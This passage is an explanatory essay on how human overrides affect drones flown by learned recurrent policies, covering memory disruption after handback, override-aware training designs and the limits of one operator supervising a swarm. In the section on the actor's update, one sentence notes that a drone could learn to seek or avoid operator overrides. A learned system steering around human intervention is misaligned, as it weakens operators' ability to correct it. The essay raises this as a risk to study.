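The operator steers the third drone clear of the boom and lets go of the controls. The drone is now in a position that the policy's own actions did not lead to. If the policy has a memory, it now includes five seconds of flight under the operator's control. Either change can cause a crash after the policy takes over again.

A policy with memory, known as a recurrent policy, keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it at every step:

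zₜ = F(zₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is what the drone observes at step t and F is a learned function. The policy picks its command from zₜ, so the command can depend on anything the drone has observed since take-off. Conrad and colleagues used a common kind of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which also has a longer-lasting store called the cell state:

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ

The network keeps a share fₜ of the old content and adds a share iₜ of the new content c̃ₜ, recalculating both shares at every step. If it always kept 95% of the old content, 36% would remain after 20 steps and 8% after 50.

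These updates continue during an override, so observations from the operator's manoeuvre gradually replace what the drone stored about the street before the crane. The simulated drone in these experiments receives its last two executed actions as an input, but nothing marks them as the operator's.

### A task that needs memory

Conrad and colleagues simulated one drone flying at 1.5 metres per second across a flat square, 20 metres on a side. The policy sets only how fast the drone turns, ten times a second. Ten intruder aircraft move through the same square at 0.5 metres per second and change heading at random. The drone has to reach its destination within 50 seconds without hitting any of them.

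The drone receives data on at most the three nearest intruders within 8 metres. These data refresh every 0.2 to 0.6 seconds and have a 15% chance of being missing at any step. The direction and distance of the destination are available for half a second and then missing for four seconds. A policy without memory reached the destination in only about 10% of flights, even with three intruders. The recurrent policy succeeded in more than 75% of flights at each stage of training and advanced to ten intruders.

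To find out what the memory held, the researchers fitted linear formulas that estimate a quantity from the hidden state. A score of 1 means a perfect estimate. The drone's own position scored at least 0.80, and the distance to the nearest intruder scored 0.72. That distance three seconds in the future scored 0.69, so the memory also contained a rough forecast of the traffic.

### Matched flights with and without an override

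The researchers flew each scenario twice, with the same starting positions and random seed. In one flight the policy flew alone, and in the other a program acting as supervisor took control for one or two seconds. The researchers counted a mission as lost if the drone failed in the flight with the override but succeeded in the flight without it. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 1.5 seconds of handback, so that they did not attribute a crash to the policy when the supervisor had returned control just before impact.

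The supervisors differed in skill and purpose. One knew the exact position of every aircraft and steered towards the destination, while another only turned away from the nearest intruder. A hostile one steered towards the nearest intruder but avoided an immediate collision. Another flew straight on, as a drone might when its radio link fails. With two-second overrides, the hostile supervisor caused 30% of missions to fail, and flying straight on caused 23% to fail. The supervisor with exact information caused the fewest failures, but even its overrides made some flights fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

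These percentages count the missions an override ruined but not the ones it saved. In dense traffic, any small change of path can turn a success into a failure or the reverse. If a policy completes 75% of its flights and an override only randomizes the outcome again at the same success rate, 0.75 × 0.25, or 19%, of the pairs will count as lost, and just as many failures will become successes. Chance of this kind can account for losses of at most 25%, whatever the completion rate. A loss of 23% is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself, but some of the later tests produced losses far above 25%.

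### Bad position or bad memory

Experiments on simulated robot arms show how much a bad starting position can reduce a policy's success, even when its memory is undisturbed. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started policies partway through tasks that had already gone wrong, with an empty history. One policy completed 98.83% of tasks from the normal start but only 48.00% from these positions. Another did slightly worse from the normal start (94.17%) but better from these positions (64.40%). A drone's ordinary success rate may therefore be a poor guide to how well it copes after handback. The researchers chose situations of medium difficulty, so the figures do not estimate how often a handback fails.

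In a second set of tasks, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of situations they had got into themselves, while other policies recovered from 58% to 70% of the same situations. Some of this gap reflects how the situations were selected, since each began with a failure by the policy that got into it. But an operator who steers a drone around the crane also returns it to the policy that flew it toward the boom. If the drone ends the detour facing another part of the crane, that policy may well make the same mistake again.

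Conrad and colleagues separated the effect of memory from that of position. They replayed the undisturbed flight up to the moment of handback, then replaced its memory with the one from the overridden flight, keeping the drone's position and current observation the same. They report that this raised the collision rate after handback by 4.6%, but don't say whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. If it is percentage points, the swap caused about one extra collision in 22 flights. A relative increase would raise a collision rate of 15% by only about 0.7 points.

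The transplant shows that memory alone can cause collisions, though it may exaggerate the effect. The transplanted memory came from a drone that had flown somewhere else, so some of its contents, such as the drone's own position, may have been wrong for the new flight. After a real override, the drone's memory and position at least come from the same flight.

After an override, the linear formulas recovered less information from the hidden state, especially about the past, which new observations cannot replace. Conrad and colleagues sorted the flights into four groups by the size of this loss. In the group with the smallest loss, 39% of missions failed because of the override, compared with 54% in the group with the largest. The link between information loss and failure remained after they controlled for the drone's displacement, its heading error and its distance from the nearest intruder.

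The disturbance also lasts longer than the fading of old memory would suggest. The difference between the two networks' memories shrank when the researchers gave both identical observations after handback, but it shrank much more slowly in real pairs of flights. The likely reason is a feedback loop in which a disturbed memory produces a different command, the command takes the drone somewhere else, and the observations from there keep the memory different. An operator who turns to another drone one second after handback could miss the problem.

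### Long overrides do more harm than several short ones

The researchers also divided the same amount of override time in different ways.

| Overrides in one flight | Total time | Longest single override | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | about 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 2 seconds | 1 second | about 37% |
| Three of 10 steps | 3 seconds | 1 second | about 35% |
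| One of 20 steps | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | about 48% |

The loss is more closely related to the length of the longest single override than to total override time. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the policy's own flying between short overrides lets its memory partly recover. But longer overrides can also change the drone's course more. At its maximum turning rate of 60 degrees per second, the drone turns 30 degrees in half a second and 120 degrees in two seconds. The comparison does not show how much of the extra loss comes from memory and how much from the larger turn.

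The operator's five-second override at the crane would last 50 steps in this simulation, two and a half times as long as the longest override in the table. Splitting it into shorter overrides would be a poor remedy, because the policy might turn the drones back towards the boom during each gap.

### Why a reset makes things worse

Conrad and colleagues tried erasing the policy's memory at handback to remove any disturbance caused by the override, but the collision rate rose. A reset also erases useful information. The destination data are missing for 40 of every 45 steps, so a drone with an erased memory usually has no record of its destination and may have to fly for up to four seconds before receiving it. It also loses its record of intruders that are no longer among the nearest three. Training resets the memory only at the start of a flight, so it doesn't cover starting with an empty memory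 in the middle of traffic.

Freezing or hiding the observations during the override did not reliably help either. Freezing them keeps false information about the operator's manoeuvre out of the memory, but it also leaves the memory with no record of where the intruders went.

Erasing memory can work in other settings. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), a learner played a cooperative cooking game and got new partners halfway through a series of ten rounds, without notice. It detected the change from its rewards, cleared its stored context and began exploring again. Its success rate was 0.435, compared with 0.553 when the partners stayed the same, while two other methods scored about 0.12. The context it cleared described partners who had left. After the override, the drone at the crane still faces the same streets and destination and most of the same traffic,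 so it needs what it stored about them.

### Telling the policy about the override

Conrad and colleagues propose keeping the memory and giving the policy two more inputs: the action it proposed at the previous step, and a signal that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that action. The policy can then learn that a sudden left turn came from the supervisor. They tested three ways of feeding these inputs into the network.

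The dual-feature design processes the override inputs and the ordinary observations separately, then joins the results and stores both in one memory. The dual-memory design gives the override inputs their own LSTM and combines the two memories only when the policy chooses a command.

The gated design uses the override inputs to adjust the observations before they reach the memory:

ẽ = α e + δ

Here e is a number the network computes from the observations, and the override inputs determine the scale α and the shift δ. Suppose e reflects the nearest intruder and equals 0.8. If an override sets α to 0.5 and δ to 0.1, the memory receives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5 instead of 0.8. The network can therefore learn which observations to give less weight to during an override.

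A policy can learn to use the new inputs only if its training includes overrides. The researchers raised the share of training flights with an override from zero to half over the first two million of five million steps. Each override began at a random moment and lasted 0.5 to 2 seconds. The standard recurrent policy went through the same training, so exposure to overrides cannot explain the differences between the designs.

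### Leaving overridden steps out of the actor's update

The networks learned with PPO, which is on-policy, so the overridden steps are a problem. For each step, PPO estimates an advantage Âₜ, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. It makes the proposed action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the policy proposed flying straight at the crane, but the operator turned left and the flight went better than predicted, PPO would make flying straight at the crane more likely.

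Conrad and colleagues prevent this by setting the advantage to zero on overridden steps. With Iₜ equal to 1 during an override, as before, the actor trains on

Ãₜ = (1 − Iₜ) Âₜ

The critic still trains on every step, as it does in Hug-DRL. The overridden steps also stay in the sequence that trains the memory. If the researchers had deleted them, the network would never have been trained to carry its memory through an override.

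This rule keeps the actor from learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't train the actor to imitate the operator's left turn, as Hug-DRL would have. The turn affects the actor only through the critic and the memory. An engineer who wants both benefits could add an imitation term for the overridden steps, but Conrad and colleagues did not test that combination.

The rule also doesn't cover the steps just before an override. Each step's advantage includes later surprises, with a weight that falls by about 6% per step at the researchers' settings. Because the researchers calculate the advantages before setting some to zero, the last steps of flying at the boom can still receive credit for the operator's rescue. This matters little when overrides start at random, as they did in training. But with a real operator who steps in at dangerous moments, a drone could learn to seek or avoid overrides,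 as the theory of modified actions predicts.

### How well the designs work

With scheduled overrides, the new designs had between 0.04 and 0.06 collisions after handback per pair of flights, compared with 0.15 for the standard policy. They had between 0.07 and 0.14 lost missions, compared with 0.23. In flights without overrides, the new designs did at least as well as the standard policy. Where they did better, part of the reduction in lost missions may be due to better flying in general, since a policy that rarely fails also loses fewer missions to chance.

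The designs differed more when the supervisor responded to danger. It took control when an intruder came within about 2 metres and returned it once all intruders were more than 3 metres away, or after six seconds at most. When the supervisor reacted with some randomness, the standard policy lost about 47% of missions and the new designs lost between 24% and 38%, with the gated design losing the fewest. When it reacted every time, the dual-feature design lost about 24% and the gated design 29%, but the dual-memory design lost about 47%, hardly better than the standard policy. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the dual-memory design receives its override inputs too late, since they affect the choice of command but not what the main memory stores.

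Finally, one person supervised 40 flights with each design and stepped in once per flight, to avoid a collision or to turn the drone towards its destination. The standard policy lost about 65% of these missions, and the new designs lost between 21% and 25%. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide, even with only 40 flights per design. The 65% is also far above the 25% that changes in luck could explain. But one person's timing and steering cannot represent operators in general, and the same person flew with every design.

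None of these rates applies directly to a city, because the experiments put ten intruders in 400 square metres, about the area of one and a half tennis courts, and the drone could neither climb nor stop. The researchers also call for training with more random seeds, since two networks with the same design can turn out differently. The experiments do support the ranking of the designs, in which a policy that receives information about the override copes better than one that doesn't. The simple dual-feature design did about as well as the gated one, so the information itself probably matters more than elaborate processing.

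### Checking the policy before it regains control

The operator can also delay handback until the policy seems ready. Research on handover has mostly looked at the person's readiness, and *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation* (Grindley, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) reviews that work for uncrewed aircraft. Some systems return control without any check. On the drone-defence platform in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a person can take over individual simulated drones, and the learned agent regains control when none of the operator's waypoints remain, regardless of what the agent would do next.

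*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), a system for two-armed robots, checks the policy before returning control to it. While the operator steers, the policy keeps generating short sequences of actions in the background. A program searches recordings of successful runs for camera images similar to the current ones and compares each generated sequence with what the robot did there. It searches every stage of the task because the operator may have moved the work forward. Control returns only after several acceptable sequences in a row, and a single bad one restarts the count.

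On a drone, this check would catch a disturbed memory if the disturbance already affected the policy's proposals. At the crane, the policy would have to stop proposing a turn back towards the boom before it regained control. But if the cameras missed the boom, the recordings would show a clear street and support flying straight on. A policy could also pass the check and go wrong later, because the feedback loop that Conrad and colleagues describe starts only after handback.

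### Handback among neighbours

No published experiment seems to have measured what happens when control returns to a swarm whose drones fly by learned policies with memory. Conrad and colleagues leave the multi-agent case to future work. The rest of this section combines their results with evidence from simpler systems.

Unlike the simulated intruders, which ignore the drone, neighbours in a swarm react to it. During a five-second override at 10 metres per second, every drone covers 50 metres, so the third drone may have different neighbours when its learned policy regains control. The feedback loop can then run through several drones. An odd command from the third drone can make the second swerve, and that swerve enters the third drone's memory. Neighbours that give way could equally weaken this feedback, and no available result shows which effect is stronger.

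Neighbouring drones may also have formed expectations about how the overridden drone behaves. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained recurrent agents with PPO in a two-player cooking game and found that the agents' memories encoded how fast the partner was at each task. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, the agent adapted, and its memory came to resemble one from games with the new kind of partner. The agent had met such swaps in half of its training games. For a neighbouring drone, an override is like two partner swaps, one when the operator takes control of the other drone and one when the learned policy resumes. *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (2023) warns that such changes within a single run can lead to poor coordination.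 This is another reason to send the override signal to the neighbours, whose training should also include overrides of other drones.

Short overrides may also be less desirable in a swarm. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people steer 40 simulated ground robots, which needed time after each command to agree on a direction. Frequent, short commands made the group less cohesive. With a ten-second delay each way, people issued about 18 commands instead of 28, and the robots stayed better connected but found fewer targets. Several short overrides might therefore spare the third drone's memory but repeatedly disturb its neighbours.

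The closest evidence on handback in a formation comes from robots that follow fixed rules and have no learned memory. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, gave every robot an ordinary controller and a proven safe one. For each pair of neighbours, the robot calculates a safety margin:

h = √(4a(d − d_min)) − v

Here d is the distance between the two robots, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, v is the speed at which they approach each other, and a is the maximum acceleration of each robot. The safe controller takes over if the worst possible next step could use up the margin. The ordinary controller regains control only when m such steps would not use up the margin with any neighbour.

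Suppose two robots are 3 metres apart and closing at 1 metre per second. They must stay at least 2 metres apart, and each can accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared. The margin is √20 − 1, or about 3.5, and one worst-case step of 0.1 seconds would reduce it by about 1.2. A robot already under its ordinary controller would stay under it, but if m is 3, a robot under the safe controller would have to wait to switch back, because it needs a margin of 3.7. This stricter condition prevents control from switching back and forth. In a simulation of 15 robots, no pair came too close, and the safe controller was active only 2.5% of the time.

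A drone swarm could use the same condition, so that the third drone regains control only when it has enough margin from each neighbour. But that margin depends only on positions and speeds, and a drone with a large margin can still have a disturbed memory. It would make sense to require both an acceptable margin and acceptable proposals.

Overriding several drones raises the chance that at least one will collide after handback. Suppose the operator holds all four delivery drones short of the crane and then releases them at once. If each had a 15% chance of a collision after handback, independently of the others, the chance of at least one collision would be 48%. At 5% each, it would be 19%. The chances would probably not be independent, since every drone would return among neighbours that were also recovering. Releasing the drones one at a time would let each rejoin a swarm that is flying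 normally, but the last drone would then have the longest override.

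## How much correction a swarm needs and how many drones one operator can supervise

An operator who releases four drones one at a time has to watch the first recover while still holding the last. With more drones, one person soon falls behind, and this happens sooner if the drones often need help, which depends partly on how well people corrected them in training.

### Correcting five drones in training

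*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* provides the most direct evidence. In its experiment, five simulated drones defend an airport's restricted zone against one attacker. They fly on a flat map at up to 10 metres per second and must come within 10 metres of the attacker to disable it. At each step, a drone can only turn left or right. It receives the positions of the attacker and the zone, but not of its teammates.

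Eleven people supplied two kinds of training data. In the first round, they directed all five drones by clicking waypoints on the map. In the second, a trained policy flew the drones, and the participants stepped in when they saw a need. The researchers collected 500 demonstrations of each kind and kept only episodes that the defenders won. New drones then learned from scratch, with 30% of each training batch coming from the demonstrations and 70% from their own flying.

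The new drones used a form of Q-learning with an extra loss on the demonstrated steps:

J = max[Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, h)

Here h is the demonstrated action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the person turned left, and the network assigns a value of 1.0 to left and 0.9 to right. The loss is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.7, and training reduces it until the value of left exceeds that of right by 0.8. Unlike Hug-DRL, this method doesn't filter out bad corrections, so a clumsy turn in a winning episode counts as much as the decisive one.

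In the harder of two scenarios, drones that learned from corrections passed a success rate of 80% within 1,000 episodes. The paper gives two figures for drones that learned without demonstrations, 3,500 episodes and "5,000 or more", so corrections made learning at least three times as fast. Corrections also worked better than 500 demonstrations by the trained policy alone or 500 by people in full control. But the 1,000 episodes exclude training the policy that people corrected, which a team starting from nothing would have to do first.

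The researchers attribute the advantage to the variety of the corrected flights, which covered 4,116 more distinct points on the map than the trained policy's own flights and 2,761 more than the flights under full human control. This is plausible, since a person takes the drones to places the policy would have avoided and the policy then flies on from there. But the experiment did not separate the effect of variety from the effects of other differences between the three sets of flights.

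Participants also reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting the swarm than when fully controlling it, as measured by the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. However, everyone did the full-control round first, so practice may explain part of the difference. Only 11 of the 30 people who agreed to take part finished. The interface also had a pause button, which an operator supervising drones over a real city would not have.

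### How much advice is too much

*A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* varies the amount of advice in a similar defence task. The advice in training came from a rule-based program and a trained agent, which stood in for people. One human expert took part, but only in tests after training. In simplified form, the actor's loss is

−β Q(s, μ(s)) + (1 − β)(μ(s) − u)²

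where μ(s) is the actor's action and u is the action in the training record. If β is 1, the drone learns only from its critic, and if β is 0, it only imitates.

Drones that received advice 10% of the time learned faster and performed better than drones without advice. With advice 20% of the time, they did better still, and results varied less between training runs. Drones that received advice 100% of the time only imitated it, and they performed poorly from starting positions they had not seen in training. The researchers explain that these drones never had a chance to explore.

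They conclude that an engineer should give neither too little advice nor too much. The case against too much is stronger, because 10% was still better than none and only fell short of the possible improvement. They tested no amounts between 20% and 100%, so the best amount could be 30% or 80%.

The share of advice may matter less than the number of different examples. In the 2023 airport experiment, raising the share of demonstrations in each batch from 30% to 50% or 70% made no significant difference, but increasing the store of demonstrations from 2,500 to 5,000 and 10,000 improved the drones' performance. A trained policy supplied these demonstrations, so the result may not hold for human ones. Wu and colleagues' driving experiment also supports this view, since intermittent help led to about the same final reward as continuous help. Ten corrections at different obstacles would therefore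 probably teach the delivery drones more than ten at the same crane.

Human experience can also enter training through a built-in adviser. In *Integrating human experience in deep reinforcement learning for multi-UAV collision detection*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used one to teach drones to avoid each other. The drones learned much faster and earned a higher average reward than drones trained without one. In simulations and real flights, the researchers also combined the learned policy with a conventional controller, which made flight safer. This safety improvement is weak evidence for the adviser's value, because the controller contributed to it.

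A larger swarm does not necessarily need more advice in training. In the 2025 study, software assigns each drone the nearest attacker, and the drone's policy needs only that attacker's relative position, so the same policy can fly any number of drones. After training with 20% advice, it controlled 50 defenders that stopped 100 attackers in a simulation. Supervising a swarm in service is different, because each additional drone may need rescuing.

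### Return on human effort

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, treat human attention as a scarce resource. They study fleets of robots that share one policy, receive help from a few people and learn by imitating that help. They compare ways of assigning people to robots by the return on human effort:

(M / N) × R / (1 + H)

M is the number of people, N the number of robots, R the robots' total reward, and H the total time people spend helping. The 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. The aim is to find the assignment rule with the highest expected return.

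Suppose one operator supervises five delivery drones that earn 1 point per delivery. Hoque and colleagues count human time, H, in hundreds of steps, so 400 steps of help make H equal to 4.

| Steps of help | Deliveries | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | (1/5) × 20 / 5 = 0.8 |
| 100 | 16 | (1/5) × 16 / 2 = 1.6 |
| 0 | 10 | (1/5) × 10 / 1 = 2.0 |

In these invented figures, the return is highest when the operator does nothing, even if every missing delivery ended in a crash. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a designer might prefer to minimise failures where safety matters. For drones over a city, an engineer could set a limit on crashes and compare returns only among the assignment rules that stay within it.

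Their own assignment rule, C.U.R., gives each robot a priority at every step. Robots that have failed and need a restart come first, followed by those with high uncertainty and then those at high risk. The system measures uncertainty by training several copies of the policy on different parts of the data and checking how much they disagree. A separate critic estimates risk as the probability that the robot will fail. A person who starts helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, so that people do not switch back and forth between robots.

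Early in training, C.U.R. leaves failed robots idle. People instead demonstrate the task to the robots that still work, because restarting a robot with a poor policy usually leads to another failure. Drones would have to go through this stage in a simulator.

Hoque and colleagues tested C.U.R. on 100 simulated robots, with ten trained programs as supervisors. The robots learned to walk on two or four legs or to turn a cube in a mechanical hand. They completed more tasks under C.U.R. than under the other rules, with up to 8.8 times the return on human effort. This higher return does not imply fewer failures. In the cube task, C.U.R. led to more restarts than the other rules.

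The lead was small in a test where two people helped four real robot arms push cubes around a table over the internet. One reason is that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes a policy that imitates them uncertain even when no help is needed. Drone operators could cause the same problem if some passed the crane on the left and others on the right.

### One operator and five drones

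In a hypothetical example of C.U.R. applied to drones, each step lasts one second, each restart takes five seconds, and the operator stays with a drone for at least five seconds. A drone counts as uncertain or at risk if its score is above 0.5.

| Drone | Situation | Uncertainty | Risk | Place under C.U.R. | Place if risk comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal flight | 0.1 | 0.1 | No help | No help |
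| 2 | Stopped on a roof, needs a restart | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Flying at a boom its sensors miss | 0.1 | 0.1 | No help | No help |
| 4 | Hovering in front of unfamiliar scaffolding | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Drifting towards a façade in a gust | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |

C.U.R. sends the operator to the drone on the roof, then to the one at the scaffolding. The fifth drone waits ten seconds and probably hits the façade. This order suits robots that can wait, such as a robot arm beside a cube, but a flying drone often can't. If risk came first, the operator would rescue the fifth drone at once, and the second and fourth would lose only time.

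Neither order would direct the operator to the third drone, which is about to crash. All copies of its policy output the same action, flying straight ahead, and the risk critic receives the same incomplete sensor data. An operator who relied on the ranking would skip this drone along with the one that is fine, so the operator also needs some time to check drones that the system has not flagged.

Hoque and colleagues also assume that the robots in these experiments are independent and do not coordinate, so a correction to one has no immediate effect on the others. In a swarm, steering the fifth drone away from the façade could send it into the path of the fourth. The ranking would reflect that danger only after the fourth drone's risk had risen. Before choosing an override, a rule for swarms should also estimate how each option would affect nearby drones.

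Conrad and colleagues found that an override has lasting effects, and the five-second minimum could also help with these. If the operator spent part of that time watching the drone after handing back control, they would be less likely to leave it too early.

### When two drones need help at once

A common estimate of how many robots one person can handle is the fan-out, which Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, explain in their account of a military swarm. It is

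(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. Suppose each drone needs an override every ten minutes on average. If the operator takes five seconds to find the drone and understand its situation, and another five to steer it, the fan-out is (600 + 10) / 10 = 61 drones.

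An operator with 61 drones would be busy every second and could help each one immediately only if no two needed help at once. If the drones get into trouble independently and at random times, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the other 60 will need help during a ten-second override. With five drones, the chance is 6%. With 20 drones, the chance stays below 1% only if each drone flies for more than five hours on average between overrides.

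Even these figures may be too optimistic, because failures can cluster, as they seem to have done in the LEARN simulations. Hoque and colleagues also assume that people always understand the situation and can switch between robots instantly, but in the example above, finding the drone and understanding its situation took half the operator's time.

Taranta and colleagues note that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if the robots work independently, but can grow faster if they have to coordinate closely. In their example, two vehicles push the corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. Two drones carrying one load on cables would pose a similar problem, since correcting either drone would disturb the other.

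### What people can keep track of

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people monitor a swarm whose size changes. Thirty-four participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participant then had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

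Participants usually rated the workload the same or higher after the swarm shrank slightly between clips, and the same or lower after it grew slightly, compared with when its size stayed the same. Their accuracy barely changed in either case. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the strain of watching a larger swarm lingers, while a gradual increase lets people adapt. Participants may also have adjusted too little from their previous rating. Someone who has just rated the workload of ten drones as 4 may give eight drones another 4, even if they would otherwise have chosen 3.

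When the number of drones changed by eight or more, the pattern in the workload ratings faded, and accuracy now fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues recommend increasing a swarm in small steps and using larger changes to "shock" the operator out of leftover strain. Because large increases reduced accuracy, larger changes make sense only when removing drones. An operator who takes over eight drones from a colleague should probably receive them two at a time.

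The study doesn't establish how many drones a person can safely supervise. The participants knew that a drone would vanish in every clip, two to four seconds after the start, whereas an operator may wait hours for something to go wrong. Software could also report a missing drone automatically, as the researchers point out. The drone flying toward the crane's boom is harder to spot than a missing one because it stays in its place among the others, and the only sign of trouble is the crane in front of it.

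### Commanding 174 vehicles

Operators controlled much larger swarms in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two teams sent swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles through mock towns where soldiers train for urban combat. At the last exercise, in November 2021, one person on Taranta and colleagues' team controlled 174 vehicles, 84 of them in the air.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They measured the workload of the other team's two commanders, who had both helped develop the system. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used these data to estimate each commander's overall workload every five seconds. Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3%) indicated overload.

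Some periods were more difficult than the average. During a demonstration for visitors, one commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and happened on another day, when very few vehicles were flying but the commander was struggling with communications and software faults. The number of active drones is therefore a poor guide to how busy the operator is.

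The estimates also lack a measurement of visual workload, the part that matters most for spotting danger. The commanders' virtual-reality headsets left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. If watching a hundred vehicles is harder than watching one, the 3% figure is too low. But the estimates could also be too high, because stress may have raised them by increasing the commanders' heart and breathing rates.

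More importantly, the commanders had a different job from the operator at the crane. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compares a swarm commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. A commander could order a search of a building and let the software choose suitable vehicles nearby. One such order was meant to send out almost 60 vehicles. The drones planned their own routes with conventional software and climbed above the buildings and trees on the way. If a drone got stuck, it first tried to free itself. The commander could also order a "nudge", which made it climb and plan a new route.

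Both commanders said that having to select individual vehicles increased their workload, and one described being "stuck in the mud", unable to attend to anything else. In one test, a commander had to launch only simulated drones from a display that also showed real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area. An override at the crane always requires this kind of selection, because the operator has to find one particular drone and steer it.

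The commanders also lacked the information they needed to notice the crane. They saw the vehicles as symbols on a three-dimensional map, without live video. The team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. A crane put up after the area was mapped would have appeared on the display only if a vehicle detected and reported it. Adding video for every drone wouldn't solve the problem, because one person can't watch a hundred feeds. The system would have to choose which ones to show, and it might leave out the drone heading for the boom if that drone's confidence was high.

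In one incident, an emergency developed faster than the commander could respond. On a windy day, drones of an older model began to fall soon after take-off. The display was not receiving their positions, so the commander could not order them back until the data returned, about six minutes after the launch. Swarm-level command still helped, because the commander could try to recall every drone of that model instead of rescuing them one by one, which would have been hopeless.

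Human operators may help a swarm most when they notice something about the situation as a whole. In one simulation in the 2025 defence study, three drones attacked, and the two closest to the restricted zone were decoys. The five defenders went after the decoys and let the third attacker through. When a human operator assisted the defenders, they stopped the attack. The operator had to recognise the trick but did not have to save a drone from an imminent collision. This is only one example, designed to deceive the policy, but it suggests that a person can redirect the swarm and deal with unusual problems at moderate speed, while sudden dangers to single drones need faster protection.

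The DARPA trials also had team members in the field who watched for safety problems and changed batteries, and others who looked after the communications. The ratio of 174 vehicles to one commander therefore leaves out much of the supervision, and a delivery company that used it to plan staffing would have too few people.

### Tools meant to widen the limit

Some tools save the operator from deciding where to look. Hoque and colleagues mention an advising agent, a program that filters the robots' requests for help before they reach the operator. They also describe a method that learns an operator's preferences while they supervise four robots, then uses those preferences to help them supervise twelve. Both could save time, but they share C.U.R.'s weakness. A filter can pass on only the requests it receives, and a program that learns from an operator's choices will tend to miss the dangers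 the operator missed.

Other tools show the operator less detail. According to Hunt and colleagues, displays that summarize a swarm, for example as a heat map, can lower workload, but operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults. A summary of the four delivery drones might show the group moving normally down the street while one drone heads for the boom.

Touch can give operators information that would otherwise demand their visual attention. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, linked a group of simulated drones to a hand-held device. The drones follow fixed rules that keep each one able to exchange information with the rest, directly or through other drones. When the operator's steering threatens these communication links, the device pushes the operator's hand in a direction that would preserve them.

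Twenty people tried three ways of steering the group, each with and without this feedback.

| What the person steered | Measured result with touch feedback | Participants' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| One drone, with the others following | Faster completion (p < 0.001) | More effective (p = 0.030) |
| A virtual point that pulls several drones | No significant difference in time | More effective (p = 0.042) |
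| The centre, rotation and spread of the whole group | Larger area explored (p = 0.036) | More intuitive (p = 0.012) |

The clearest result is the shorter time with one drone, but Bernard gives a likely explanation other than touch. Without feedback, the rules for staying connected still partly influenced the drone the person was steering, while with feedback it followed only the person's commands. The other results are weaker, because the study made nine such comparisons. A standard correction for that number would require a p-value below about 0.006, and only the difference in time meets it.

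Bernard also concludes that touch feedback reduces mental load, but the study did not measure mental load. The device also did not warn of obstacles or show which drone needed help. The feedback might still be useful during an override at the crane, because an operator watching the boom could feel that the third drone was about to lose contact with the others. It would not let the operator steer two drones away from danger at the same time.

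A system could also adjust to the operator's workload. Adams and colleagues report that an earlier system used the same kind of workload estimates to change how much a person had to do while supervising a simulated aircraft, and that overall performance improved. A swarm system could hold back new flights when the operator became overloaded. However, each estimate draws on 30 seconds of data, so the system would respond better to 15 minutes of heavy workload than to a sudden emergency.

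The simplest remedy is a second operator, which Adams and colleagues tried on the last day. The two commanders divided their part of the town into an eastern and a western half. One found the work easier than before, but the other found it harder because they had to keep each other informed and could not always tell whose orders had caused something near the boundary. With learned drones that react to their neighbours, overrides near the boundary would be dangerous, since each operator might steer a drone into the path of the other's. Giving each operator a separate group of drones and keeping the groups far enough apart would reduce that danger but leave less airspace for flying.

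## Automatic safeguards for dangers too fast for the operator

Suppose two delivery drones are flying towards each other along a street. They are 60 metres apart and closing at 20 metres per second, so they will collide in 3 seconds. An operator has to see the danger, take control and move one of the drones aside before then.

| Stage | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| The video reaches the operator | 0.17 s | 2.83 s |
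| The operator notices the danger and takes control | 2.63 s | 0.20 s |
| The command reaches the drone | 0.03 s | 0.17 s |

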